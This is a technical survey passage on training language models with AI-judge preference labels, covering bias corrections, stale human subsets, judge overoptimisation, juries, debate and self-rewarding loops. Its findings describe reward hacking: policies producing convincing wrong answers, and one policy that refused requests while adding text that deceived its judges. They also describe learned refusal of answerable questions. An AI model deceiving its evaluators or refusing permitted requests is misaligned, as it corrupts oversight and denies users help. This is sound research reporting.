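An unbiased estimate isn't always the most accurate one. If the judge's bias is tiny, trusting its 10,000 labels outright gives a smaller error than correcting them with 500 noisy human labels. Frankel and colleagues' method, ABC-Align, lets training settle between the two. At each step it calculates three gradients, which are directions in which to change the model:

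update = a · (human labels on the checked pairs)
+ b · (AI labels on the unchecked pairs)
+ (1 − a − b) · (AI labels on the checked pairs)

Setting a to 1 gives the unbiased correction, with b in the role of λ. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 trains on AI labels alone. In general, a share 1 − a of the judge's bias remains. With unlimited AI labels, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + F)

where B is the size of the judge's bias and F is the lowest variance that an unbiased correction can reach.

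In the win-rate example, B is 8 points and F is about 3.7 (a standard error of 1.9 points), so a should be 0.94, which is nearly a full correction. If the bias were only 1 point, a should be 0.21, and the typical error would fall from 1.9 points with a full correction to 0.9. But the developer would have to know that the bias is small, and can only estimate it from 500 human labels with a standard error of 2.2 points. ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training, using differences between batches. The theory behind this assumes new human-labelled pairs at every step, but a developer with a small subset has to reuse the same pairs.

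*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about ranking items from comparisons. Relying on AI judges reduces the error while human labels are scarce, but once there are enough human labels, any fixed difference between AI and human preferences becomes the main source of error. Suppose a developer ranks 41 answers and assumes that the human scores follow the AI judges' common ranking. Under the paper's formula, this assumption helps as long as the number of human comparisons times the extra error the assumption causes is below 19.5. If the extra error is 0.01, the assumption starts to do harm at about 1,950 comparisons. The method therefore adjusts how much it relies on the AI judges as human evidence accumulates.

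Frankel and colleagues tested ABC-Align on reward models with several real AI judges, which they call teachers. Humans labelled 5% of the training pairs. The figures are accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

| Teacher | Agreement with people | Human labels only | Uncorrected mixture | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
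| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

These teachers tend to disagree with people about length and formatting, so the table is better evidence about judge bias than the tests with randomly flipped labels. Both corrections beat the uncorrected mixture every time, and ABC-Align beat the unbiased correction by 3–7 points.

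The last row is odd, though, because labels from a scorer that agrees with people half the time should carry almost no information, yet training with them raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. DeDPO has a similar result. With labels from CLIP, an older image model that matched people on only about half the pairs, SD1.5 scored 21.90, compared with 21.76 for human labels alone. SDXL gained nothing from CLIP's labels. I suspect that part of the gain in both studies comes from steadier training rather than from information in the AI labels. Replacing the AI labels with coin flips would help to separate the two effects.

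ABC-Align also did well with DPO when 10% of the AI labels were flipped at random. With trusted labels on 5% of the pairs, the policy ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the unbiased correction and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. Without AI labels, even trusted labels on 30% of the pairs gave only 68%, so on this measure the AI labels replaced more than five sixths of the trusted ones. However, an AI judge that was wrong on only 10% of pairs, and at random, would be unusually good.

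### Why an old subset expires

All these corrections need human-labelled pairs that resemble the pairs the judge labels alone, and each round of training makes an old subset less representative. Debiased DPO uses its weights to compensate. If π_old wrote the human-labelled answers and π_new wrote the AI-labelled ones, the weight for a pair is

w = [ π_new(A) / π_old(A) ] × [ π_new(B) / π_old(B) ]

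This is called a density ratio. A pair that the new policy is 25 times likelier to produce counts 25 times as much.

Take the padded answers from the opening example, which appeared in 2% of the first policy's pairs. A subset of 500 contains about ten such pairs. Once padded pairs make up half of what the policy produces, those ten have to carry half of the total weight. The corrected figure is still right on average, but it now depends largely on ten human labels. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

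n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If the weights add up to 1, each of the ten pairs has a weight of 0.05 and each of the other 490 has about 0.001. The squared weights add up to 0.0255, so n_eff is 1 / 0.0255, or about 39. With effectively 39 labels instead of 500, the standard error of the judge's 8-point gap rises from 2.2 points to about 8, and the developer can no longer be confident that the judge has any bias.

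Real weights can become far more uneven, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Suppose both answers in a pair have 200 tokens. The pair's weight is 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54, if the new policy makes every token 1% more likely, and about 0.02 if it makes every token 1% less likely.

We can relate the loss to the KL divergence between the two policies. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, then

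n_eff = n × e^(−4 × KL)

where KL is the divergence per answer.

| KL divergence per answer | Effective size of a 500-pair subset |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 335 |
| 0.25 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 68 |
| 1 | 9 |

A divergence of 0.5 averages only 0.0025 per token over a 200-token answer, so even modest training can leave a human-labelled subset too outdated to correct AI labels reliably.

Capping the weights, as DIPO does, makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 5, the ten padded pairs would carry about 17% of the weight instead of half, and the correction would understate the problem with padding. No weights can correct for a kind of answer that is missing from the old subset. The developer calculates the effective sample size from the old pairs, so it can't show that such answers are missing, and a high value doesn't prove that the correction still works. A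 low value is still a good reason to collect new labels.

Frankel and colleagues avoided the weights in an experiment with a policy that changed throughout training. The policy solved school mathematics problems, and at every step an automatic check against the correct answers provided trusted scores for its latest attempts. Accuracy reached 72.1% with trusted scores for only 5% of the prompts, and the unbiased correction scored 1.5–2 points lower across the experiments. Human labels couldn't replace the automatic check here, because people can't label new pairs at every step.

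For ordinary preference labels, the nearest equivalent is to draw each round's subset from that round's answers. All the weights are then 1, and the third term in the regret bound disappears, although the correction still doesn't cover the answers that the policy gives later in the round. Old subsets remain useful if the developer changes the judge. The new judge can label the same pairs for a few dollars, and the developer can compare its labels with the human ones to measure its error on those answers. Changing the policy costs more because people have to label its new answers.

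## Training for a long time against the same AI judge

As training moves the policy towards answers that a fixed AI judge overrates, the judge's earlier agreement with people becomes a poorer guide to how well it labels the new answers. In several 2026 experiments, researchers trained policies against a single judge for many steps, and the judge's ratings usually rose much more than the quality of the answers.

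### How a fixed judge loses accuracy

The arithmetic is simplest when every answer is either right or wrong. Let a be the share of the policy's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

approval rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers right, which raises a, or by making the wrong answers more convincing, which raises f. Even with a fixed judge, f can rise because it depends on which wrong answers the policy gives.

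*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports almost only the second effect. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school maths problems in a format that left no room for written reasoning, so only 21% of its answers were right. The model judged its own answers without seeing the solutions and was trained with DPO to give the kind it accepted. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A frozen copy of the original model also went from accepting 65% of the wrong answers to accepting 89%, so the trained model becoming a more lenient judge does not fully explain the rise. In one run, the share of answers that the judge graded correctly fell from about 48% to 27%.

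The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, 1 − a, and Zhou chose a setting where that share was large. When the same model could reason step by step and got 84% of answers right, the gap was only 9 points. Preference tasks rarely limit the gap this tightly, because most answers could both be better and look better than they do.

Rewarding correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted raised accuracy by three points and barely changed the gap. The problem therefore came from the judge's rewards, not the training method.

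### What fresh labels can fix

Wolf and colleagues simulated training with fresh labels that were always correct. In each of four rounds, a gold judge with 7 billion parameters stood in for people and labeled 1,000 new pairs of answers from a policy with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from those labels, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. The researchers repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

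In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point overoptimised badly, and their gold scores fell below zero. Fresh labels prevented this in later rounds. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the gold judge's. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from every round so far. By the fourth round, the reward model has four times as many labels, so the improvement isn't due to freshness alone. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 labels also avoided the collapse, which suggests that fresh labels help even when the total number of labels stays the same.

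Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Better labels did not reverse this within the rounds they ran.

If an AI judge replaced the gold judge, fresh labels would bring the reward model closer to the AI judge's preferences but not to people's, and the reward model would also copy the AI judge's mistakes more exactly.

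### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

The clearest tests of a fixed judge have it score every answer during training, so an outdated reward model can't explain a decline.

None of these tests used human raters to compare the trained policies. Most used questions with checkable answers, so they could measure accuracy exactly but not tone, length or other matters of taste on which people and AI judges may differ. The closest human evidence is still Li and colleagues' study, in which annotators found fewer satisfactory answers as training on GPT-3.5's labels continued.

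Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the most capable models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge voted on each solution eight times to reduce random noise, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

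The policy's accuracy on new problems started slightly below the judge's own 67%, peaked at 72.6%, and then declined while its reward kept rising. A policy trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%. A developer who stopped training against the judge at the peak would have gained several points. But the researchers used an answer key to find the peak, and a developer who had one wouldn't need the judge.

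Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared eight judges on the same school maths problems as Zhou, using much smaller policies than Zhou's. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which got 33% of new problems right before training. Ranking accuracy is the chance that, before training, the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The last column shows how much of its original ability to reject wrong answers the judge had lost by steps 101–150. For example, a judge that rejected 80% of wrong answers at first and 20% later lost 75% of that ability.

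| Judge | Ranking accuracy | Answers accepted, before → after | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps | Rejection ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 9% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 2% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 11% | 83% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 21% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 30% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 25% | 82% |
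| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% | 37% |

Judges that ranked solutions better at the start generally held up better, and within each family the larger judge lost less. Size is a poor guide across families, though, since the loss ranged from 37% to 85% among judges with seven or eight billion parameters. The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

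The best judge in the table prevented a decline but produced no lasting improvement. The judge may not be why, because Wang also rewarded the 0.5-billion-parameter policy for correct answers and found no clear gain. The weaker judges do seem to have caused the steep falls, since the policy's accuracy stayed at about 32% when it was rewarded for correct answers. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers but made no detectable gain with any judge.

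### The judge's ability and its lead over the policy

A policy that improves over several rounds may become as capable as a fixed judge. If the safety of training against a judge depends on how much more capable it is than the policy, developers need a stronger judge every few rounds. If it depends mainly on the judge's own ability, they can use a good judge for longer.

Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge failed sooner with the same policy. This fits both explanations, because weakening the judge reduces both its ability and its lead over the policy. To separate the explanations, Wang compared a 3-billion-parameter judge scoring the 0.5-billion policy with a 7-billion judge scoring the 1.5-billion policy. The smaller judge had the larger lead in size and in skill at the maths task. It still lost half its ability to reject wrong answers 3.5 times sooner, and by the end it had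 lost 40 points more.

That is evidence against the lead being what matters most, but not strong evidence. Across all 12 pairings of judge and policy, the depth of the decline correlated at −0.69 with the judge's ranking accuracy and at −0.30 with its lead, and the difference between these correlations could be due to chance. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the policy could, so the experiment hardly tests what happens when a policy becomes better than its judge. The judges also gave a yes or no without reasoning first, and a policy with 1.5 billion parameters can't find every weakness in a judge that a stronger policy could.

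### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended requests, which are closer to ordinary preference training. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained three policies with four to eight billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

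Most policies trained against judges that didn't reason eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Using a larger judge made the gold judge's scores peak higher and fall later, but they still fell, even with a judge of 14 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall either.

Gold scores kept rising for policies trained with judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The judges' initial agreement with the gold judge would not have predicted this difference. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

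| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria for each request | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |

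The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the one with the lowest appeared to succeed. Results were also better when the judge wrote more reasoning. An 8B judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per answer led to a worse decline than one that wrote about 200, and the best results came with about 980.

The researchers read 100 answers from the Llama policy that had trained against the 4B reasoning judge. They found that the policy consistently refused the user's request, then added text that misled the judge about whether the request was allowed and how good the answer was. The gold judge gave these answers high marks, and it still missed the pattern after the researchers changed its instructions several times to warn about it.

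The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy beat the reference model's answers about 90% of the time. The policy had eight billion parameters and mostly refused to write, yet it ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The same method scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical requests, but a policy trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86% there with a related trick.

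Liu and colleagues report no human ratings, but people who asked for an essay are unlikely to prefer a refusal. The rising gold scores are therefore evidence that at least the policy whose answers the team describes in detail got better at deceiving the gold judge. The falling scores in the other runs may have been more informative, because the gold judge could still detect a problem.

It is unclear why imitating the gold judge's reasoning made such a difference. The smaller judges may have learned to assess quality better, so that only an elaborate trick could fool them, or they may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses, so that whatever fooled them also fooled it. The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which supplied none of the training data, so the weakness can't be limited to gpt-oss-120b and the judges that imitated it.

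Training length also matters. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, presumably when the policies learned the trick. A team that tested the reasoning judge for only 500 steps could have concluded that it was safe. Using a stronger model as an examiner would not have corrected that conclusion later, but having a person read a few dozen answers probably would have.

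### Good answers that the policy stops giving

Yue and Vance (2026) show in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that when a judge underrates a good kind of answer, even a few such mistakes can change how a policy handles a whole category of questions. These mistakes might seem less dangerous than overrating a bad kind of answer, because the policy can't earn extra reward from them.

The researchers trained models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned half a point, and a rejected answer earned 0. At the normal setting, their main judge accepted 70–80% of answers, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore set the judge to accept only the 35% of answers it rated most likely to be correct.

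Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Empire. A Llama policy got 12 of them right, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. The researchers then tested the trained policy on 187 former capitals that it could name before and that had not appeared in training. It answered "I don't know" for 98% of them. It still answered questions about present-day capitals, and when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had stopped naming.

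To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's decisions and changed only the 12 about former capitals. The policy refused 31% of new questions about former capitals when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were. A strict grader causes some refusals by itself, but the policy also treated a few rejections of one kind of question as a general rule. It refused most of the questions about former capitals whose answers the judge would have accepted.

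Mistakes about individual answers spread to new questions much less. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. The policy had memorised particular wrong answers, which were of little use on new questions.

Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the lost category, because the policy refused less on other subjects. A calibration subset could miss it too. If people check a random 5% of the 750 training answers, they have a 54% chance of seeing none of the 12 that matter. In a pipeline with rounds, the problem would also become harder to find over time. Once the policy stops giving a kind of answer, new pairs no longer contain it, and people can't tell the developer they would have preferred it.

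Preferences about form also spread. In all eight runs, policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave long answers to new questions. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, found that a judge of short Chinese essays favored brevity, choosing the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs that it labelled consistently. Training a small model on 240 of the judge's labels cut its median essay length from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300. Qian's human tests were too small to establish whether people shared the judge's preferences.

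Yue and Vance used people only to check the labels used for scoring. Three crowdworkers reviewed each of 200 items, and they agreed with the labels on 93% of the items they could settle. The study covers short factual answers, and the researchers don't know whether categories disappear in the same way from open-ended writing. They also tried a task about refusing requests, but the test was inconclusive because the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories.

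### Juries of judges

Using several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 70% of wrong answers, and the policy earns a reward only when all three accept. If their errors are independent, all three accept 34% of wrong answers (0.7³). If they always make the same errors, all three accept 70%, the same as a single judge.

Zhou tested a jury like this, with judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on the answers from the maths experiment. The jury accepted 44% of the original policy's wrong answers and 55% of the trained policy's. The Llama judge alone accepted 57% of the trained policy's wrong answers, so adding the other two judges hardly helped.

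Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. There is some evidence that they share a weakness, since all three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with the 497 expected if their errors were independent. But 497 is still 47% of the wrong answers, so most of the jury's failure came from having three lenient judges, and shared errors made it somewhat worse. Training the policy against the jury didn't solve the problem either.

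In Wang's experiments, errors carried over less from one judge to another. Wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but some of those that fooled the larger Qwen judges did. A jury may therefore be good at removing mistakes specific to one weak judge, but much less so at removing those that capable judges share.

The lost capitals were a mistake of the second kind. Four judges from different developers rejected many of the same correct answers. When one of them rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Training with a majority vote of five judges still made the two policies refuse to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

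Giving the judge better evidence about each answer helped more. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own solution before using the policy's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. The judge now accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so that share can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The method also worked as a training reward. However, it requires answers that either match or don't, so it doesn't suit tasks like essay writing, where two good answers to the same prompt will differ.

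Kenton and colleagues added a critic instead. The same policy writes a solution and, as the critic, argues against it. The critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that the solution doesn't get. The judge stayed accurate for much longer when it saw the critic's argument. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct rewards, and it stayed near that peak as training continued. When the researchers made the judge weaker, letting the policy reply to the critic made up for the difference.

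The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevents the critic from explaining a complicated mistake. Debate doesn't need answers that match, so it could in principle work for essays and advice. But a critic there could also exploit the judge's preferences in tone or style, and the maths experiments don't test whether it would.

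## When the judge is retrained on the pipeline's own output

A fixed judge makes the same mistakes in every round. If developers retrain the judge on the pipeline's own labels, its mistakes can also grow, because each round's labels help train the next round's judge.

Suppose a judge gives padded answers a 60% chance of beating plain ones, while people have no preference. If the pipeline records only the answer the judge favors, the padded answer wins every such pair. A new judge trained on those labels will prefer padding almost every time, although the labels contain no new evidence about what people like. Soft labels, which record the judge's probability, avoid that jump because the new judge learns 60% instead of 100%. Correcting the 60% to 50% still takes human labels.

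A loop also exists when people supply every label. The policy generates the answers that people compare, so training the policy changes what the next reward model learns.

### Models that judge their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model, Llama 2 70B, as both policy and judge. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score answers, kept because the scores matched human rankings. From then on, the model learned from its own labels. It wrote four answers to each prompt and gave each answer three scores out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO.

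| Version | Training added | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Answer length (version 1 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human-written answers | 65.1% | – | – |
| 1 | Scoring examples | 78.7% | 9.9% | 100 |
| 2 | Version 1's labels | 80.4% | 15.4% | 142 |
| 3 | Version 2's labels | 81.7% | 20.4% | 234 |

The model became a better judge as well as a better writer, with no new human labels. However, two rounds of self-labelling raised its agreement with human rankings by only 3 points, whereas the scoring examples based on human rankings had raised it by 13.6. The ranked answers in the test were also written by people, so the test didn't measure agreement on the model's own answers, which had more than doubled in length. Agreement on those could have fallen. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary because they had run only three iterations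 in one setting, the first of which was ordinary supervised training.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to improve the judge directly. The same model, originally Llama-3-8B-Instruct, served as policy, judge and meta-judge. As meta-judge, it compared two of its own written judgments of an answer and picked the more accurate one. DPO then trained the model to favor the judgments it had picked. Over four rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the meta-judge, it reached 35.5%.

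In this case, retraining did amplify the judge's error. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Over those two rounds, the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Because the answers stayed the same, the whole increase came from the judge becoming more lenient. A judge that gives nearly every answer top marks has little ability to separate good answers from better ones. This judge could still make some distinctions because it gave scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole numbers.

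The meta-judge's position bias also grew, from 44% to 68% on the paper's measure, and from 48% to 88% when both judgments gave the same score. The researchers had shown it every pair in both orders and reweighted the results to counter this bias. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and say the remaining position bias hindered further progress in the third.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last into the later rounds. The paper suggests this was because the model's answers had moved away from the human-written ones in the test. On pairs of the original model's answers, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57% of the time, up from 56% before training. The policy's win rate, which GPT-4 also decided, improved much more than the judge did.

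Both experiments are from 2024, and newer work suggests that such gains run out. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports that gains in several self-training projects stalled or reversed when training continued for many rounds. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) ran a preference-training loop for four rounds to teach a model new information, though the model did not judge itself. Between the second and fourth rounds, the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell in all four versions. Accuracy rose at the same time in some versions, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The loss of variety also makes later comparisons less informative.

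### Leaving out the human data

*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether old human labels help to prevent this decline, using an image generator. The researchers first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, about 6% of the full dataset. In each later round, the generator made eight images per prompt and ranked them itself, and the best and worst became a new pair. It needed no separate judge because a model trained with DPO has a built-in reward. An image scores well if the current generator is more likely to produce it than the original one was.

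The researchers mixed these pairs with the original human-labelled ones. They give the ratio of human to generated data as 0.25, which probably means one human pair for every four generated ones. The table shows the results of leaving the human pairs out of the second round. All three scores are automatic estimates of how much people would like the images or how well the images fit the prompt.

| Stage | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
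|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 20.62 | −0.013 | 26.21 |
| After training on human pairs | 20.80 | 0.072 | 26.38 |
| Round 1, with human pairs | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| Round 2, with human pairs | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| Round 2, without human pairs | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |

The paper describes this as a significant drop, but only PickScore fell below its first-round level. ImageReward still gained about 70% as much as it did with human pairs, and HPSv2 about 40% as much. The differences are small, and no people rated the images.

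The side effects are stronger evidence of trouble. After just one round without human pairs, images from different random starting points began to look alike, the generator's own reward scores became inflated, and its labels became less accurate. These are early signs of a loop in which an overconfident judge trains a less varied generator.

The human pairs came from the starting dataset, so they contained no information about the new images. They probably helped by preserving what the generator had already learned about human preferences. With these pairs, the generator kept improving on the main test for three rounds. On another set of prompts, two of the four scores fell slightly in the last version that He and colleagues tested.

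### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why self-rewarding models improve instead of collapsing. They study a simplified loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

r(A) = log π(A)

Training therefore favours answers the model was already likely to give. If the KL penalty has strength β and the latest model is the reference, the best next model gives each answer a probability proportional to π(A)^(1 + 1/β). When β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If three answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three.

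The main theorem concerns prompts on which the final model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n samples each, the share of such prompts is at most of the order of

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability the model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely one. κ measures how unsure the starting model is, as the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. The last term shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so Fu and colleagues conclude that the loop overcomes a poor start.

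But the theorem is about the model's confidence, which can rise without the model agreeing more with people. If people prefer the second answer in the example, the loop still ends with the first at 98%. Squaring never changes the order of the answers, so this idealised loop can't correct a wrong first choice. It helps only on prompts where the starting model's most likely answer is already good.

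Extra rounds also help less than the exponential suggests. The definition of c includes the starting model, so κ can't exceed 1/c. This means the last term is never larger than the first, so removing it at most halves the bound.

The self-rewarding models of 2024 scored answers through written judgments, which can rank an unlikely answer above a likely one. These models could in principle correct mistakes that the simplified loop can't, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

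### How a policy changes its next reward model

A loop can also go wrong when the labels are accurate, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show. Standard training updates the policy as if the reward model were fixed. But the policy's answers become training data for the next reward model, so a change to the policy also changes the rewards it will receive later. A gradient that takes this into account has two parts:

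full gradient = usual policy gradient + steering term

The steering term measures how each answer, once labelled, would shift the reward model's parameters, and whether that shift would raise or lower the policy's rewards. It is too expensive to calculate exactly for a large model, so the researchers approximate it. If the reward model learns directly from true scores, an answer's corrected reward is

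r(A) − s(A) × ( r(A) − U(A) )

where U(A) is the answer's true quality and s(A) reflects how strongly training on the answer would change its score. Suppose s is 0.5. A padded answer with a score of 8 and a true quality of 4 gets a corrected reward of 6. A plain answer whose score and quality are both 7 stays at 7. Standard training favours the padded answer, while corrected training favours the plain one.

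Retraining on accurate labels may not make this unnecessary, because a simple reward model may be able to learn that the padded answer is worth 4 only by making a new mistake elsewhere. Suppose people like answers best at 300 words, but the reward model can represent only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". While the policy's answers are under 300 words, the reward model learns from accurate labels that longer is better, and the policy overshoots. The reward model then learns the opposite from labels on the longer answers, and the policy overshoots in the other direction. With the full steering term, training would take the next reward model into account, and the policy could settle near 300 words.

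Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for a failure to settle on what people want. In their simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while corrected training reached it. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true scores. A larger reward model could make standard training work much better.

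They also tested the method on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, for 500 iterations. In each, the policy wrote eight answers, and the pipeline chose one by its reward, with or without the correction, for the policy to imitate. They used a frozen Llama-3.2-1B model to label the pairs for the reward model and treated its preferences as the truth. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the final policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering.

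When the correction used the true preferences, the corrected policy won 440 comparisons against the standard one and lost 256, with 121 ties. A developer wouldn't have those preferences, so the researchers also estimated the correction from the reward model's latest update. If the update reduced an answer's lead over its rival, the reward model had probably been overrating that answer. The policy corrected with this estimate won 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test for improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

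The larger gain may come partly from extra information, because the correction queried the labelling model about candidate answers and standard training did not. Both comparisons are also between trained policies, so they are evidence that the correction helped but don't show that standard training had collapsed.

In a pipeline with an AI judge, U(A) would be the judge's assessment. The correction would discourage the policy from exploiting differences between the reward model and the judge, but it would not remove the judge's bias. Debiased losses, by contrast, correct for biased labels but don't account for the policy's effect on the next reward model.

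### Small preferences that accumulate

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, remove the reward model as well, and assume that training uses people's exact preferences. They study Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. The result of many rounds depends on three settings:

- α, from 0 to 1, is how closely the reference model follows the policy. At 0 the reference never changes, and at 1 it is always the latest policy.
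- λ is the share of compared answers that the latest policy wrote, with the rest coming from a fixed source.
- η is the strength of each update. A higher η means a weaker KL penalty.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the policy starts by giving each half the time, and η is 1. Each round then raises the logarithm of A's odds to 0.1 above its value under the reference. If the reference is always the latest policy, these increases accumulate, and A's probability reaches 73% after 10 rounds, 88% after 20 and 99% after 50. If the latest policy has a weight of α = 0.9 in the reference and the original policy has the rest, A's probability levels off at 73%. With a fixed reference, it stays at 52.5% after the first round.

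Every label in this example is accurate, yet the 40% of people who prefer B gradually stop getting it. An AI judge's bias would accumulate in the same way. If a judge chose A just 51% of the time, the loop with α at 1 would still end up producing almost only A, whatever people wanted, though it would take ten times as many rounds.

Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse to a single answer always happens at α = 1 when preferences follow a sufficiently consistent order. When α is below 1, the policy keeps some variety, but it can come arbitrarily close to a single answer if ηλ / (1 − α) is large enough.

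Preferences can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, if people judge different pairs by different qualities. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability ½ + a. The balanced policy, which gives each answer a third of the time, is unstable when

α² + a²η²λ² / 3 > 1

and a policy that starts close to it keeps moving among the three answers without settling. If a is 0.3 and α is 0.9, this happens once ηλ exceeds about 2.5. With a fixed reference, ηλ has to exceed about 5.8. A developer who saw the policy's style change back and forth between rounds might blame the labels, although neither the labels nor people's preferences had changed.

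There is also a condition that guarantees a stable result for any set of preferences:

α + (ηλ / 2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1

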